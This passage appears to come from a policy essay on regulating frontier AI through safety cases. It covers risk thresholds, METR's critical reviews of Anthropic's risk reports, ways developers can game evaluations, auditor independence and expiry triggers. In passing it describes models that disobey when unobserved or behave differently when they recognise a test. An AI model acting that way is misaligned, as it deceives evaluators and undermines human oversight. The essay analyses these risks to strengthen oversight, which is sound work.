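Catastrophes are too rare to count, so counting failed attacks can't directly show that a model won't contribute to one. *Affirmative safety*, by Akash Wasil and five co-authors, proposed that a regulator set a maximum risk for each kind of harm and require developers to show that they stay below it. Its illustrative limits included 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons made with AI and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. American nuclear regulators similarly require reactor designs to have an expected rate of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

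The developer would present evidence about the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and would also have to show that it had good security, a strong safety culture and emergency plans. In one suggested test, the developer receives 100 models, an unknown number of which have learned to disobey when nobody is watching. They all give the same answers to the test questions, so the developer has to find the deceptive ones by examining their internals. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

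The numerical limits are the weakest part of the proposal. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data on AI. Even if testers could safely and repeatedly stage the conditions for a catastrophe, they would need about 300,000 trials without one to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. The developer's estimate would therefore rest mostly on judgement, and the regulator would have little basis for disputing it.

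A safety case makes the judgement easier to inspect. The developer divides a broad claim into narrower ones, each with its own evidence, so that a reader can see which claims are poorly supported. An early example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions and contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with an internal review and one by METR.

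In August 2026, Anthropic used eight main claims to assess the same risk. One was that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment was very unlikely. Anthropic supported it with four narrower claims, including ones about its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment assessment.

The strength of such an argument depends on whether its parts are independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% probability that the model is misaligned, and each of four pieces of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is well aligned. If the pieces are independent, they reduce that probability to about 1%, but if they repeat one another, they count as a single piece and reduce it only to 25%. For instance, models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which would weaken several kinds of evidence at once.

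Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those responsible for its safety case had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after the type had flown for 30 years. A developer that wants to release a model has at least as strong a reason to assume from the start that it is safe. A regulator could counter this by paying a second team to write the strongest argument that the model is dangerous.

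In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, makes the more basic objection that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, so auditing a safety case may give an impression of rigour that the science can't support. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Safety cases would still be useful, because a regulator needs an argument connecting this evidence to a decision, but the regulator shouldn't take complete documentation as a sign that the science is settled.

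### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while finding the evidence for them inadequate. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) objected that the company relied on a small, coarse survey of how its staff used the model, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what people had learned since the release, including the results of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

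METR (2026) also found several supporting claims weak in another review that spring, which covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not yet have that evidence.

The most critical review came in October from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher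 risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review, for which METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

If limited capabilities are the main reason to think a model is safe, the reassurance won't last long, because the next model will probably be more capable. The case for safety would then depend on the safeguards and alignment training that the reviewers found less convincing. Sixteen days later, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

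### How developers can game the evidence

A developer can produce a reassuring result by not trying hard to find out what a model can do. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will usually see it fail, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The best safeguard is to use outside testers who choose their own tools, have plenty of time and earn more if they find a higher level of capability.

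Developers can also choose favourable tests after seeing the results. In the biology trial, someone who wanted filters removed could have reported only that AI did not help novices complete the core sequence, while someone who wanted them kept could have reported only that it significantly helped regular attenders to grow cells. Because Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome, readers can tell which outcome the trial was designed to measure. Preregistration still allows changes. The researchers lowered the amount of virus required for success after the study ended, but they did so before learning who had used AI, and they disclosed the change.

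A claim can be accurate but too narrow. In the February report, Anthropic argued that its models couldn't fully automate research, but METR pointed out that models could speed up research dangerously before they automated all of it. A company could also prove that a model can't carry out an entire cyberattack when the danger is that it makes skilled attackers five times faster. The regulator should therefore start from the harm it wants to prevent and define the claim that the company must prove.

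Unreported runs are the hardest to detect from outside. If a jailbreak succeeds in 1% of attempts, a batch of 300 attempts has a 5% chance of containing no successes. A developer who runs 20 batches has a 63% chance of getting at least one such batch, and could then report only that one. Full reporting prevents this if the developer has to log every run, including those it abandoned, and an auditor compares the logs with the report.

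Mistakes can distort evidence in the same ways, and outside scrutiny has already exposed some. METR noticed the miscounted survey answer, and Anthropic found the transcripts from its fourth break-in while gathering material to share with METR. The German reviews of REACH dossiers also suggest that developers will often submit incomplete evidence if nobody checks it.

### What an auditor can see and do

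Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" to the company. It also said evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in a company they assess.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR didn't meet a reasonable standard of independence. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges added that METR had too few people for the job, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in its reviews, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic can release a model even if a review goes badly. A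 regulator could change this by choosing the auditor itself and making a satisfactory audit a condition of lighter controls.

Deep access can also leave the public with less to examine. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about what some of the evidence meant.

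Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence partly so that others can judge the evaluators. Anthropic's concern is also reasonable, because publishing details that speed up rivals could add to the risk. A regulator could read the full evidence in confidence and require the developer to justify each redaction. Outside scientists would still see less than Cotra wants, but the developer would no longer have the final say over what to withhold.

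### Expiry dates and triggers

Anthropic's August risk report covered models as of 15 July. When Jurkovic and colleagues published their review 97 days later, Mythos 5.1 was already in use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his article on the report, that mid-July already seemed long ago.

An approval for one unchanged model becomes outdated fairly slowly, mainly as people find better prompts and build new tools for it. An approval that covers whatever models a company develops becomes outdated as fast as those models improve. Suppose a company's best model solves 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, the regulator would restore controls at 60%, and the company's best score rises five percentage points a month. The company would reach the threshold in four months. Because progress can speed up, the regulator might let the approval expire after two.

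METR favours periodic assessments of a whole company over a separate assessment of each model. These have the advantage of covering models that the company uses only internally. But a major new model could appear the day after an assessment, so the regulator would also need triggers that restore controls before the expiry date:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model, or an old one with new tools, exceeds the tested level | The starting controls return for that capability until the developer tests it |
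| Someone finds a universal jailbreak | The developer restricts the affected requests until a fix passes outside tests |
| The developer weakens a safeguard, or a condition it relied on no longer holds | The developer repeats the tests that depended on it |
| The model contributes to serious harm | The regulator restores controls while it investigates |

When a relaxation of controls expires, the controls should return unless the developer has renewed its evidence. Otherwise the burden of proof would pass to the regulator simply because time had gone by. The developer should be able to apply for renewal early, so that a slow regulator doesn't shut down a harmless product.

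After a trigger, the regulator needs to act before it has all the facts, so false alarms are likely. It should therefore have to confirm its decision within a fixed period and publish its reasons. The developer could keep a previous version ready for customers to use in the meantime, as Anthropic did when it passed blocked requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

Once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards. A developer who wants to publish the weights of a model with a new capability should therefore have to show that the model would be safe enough without safeguards, and to leave a margin for the better tools that people will later build around it.
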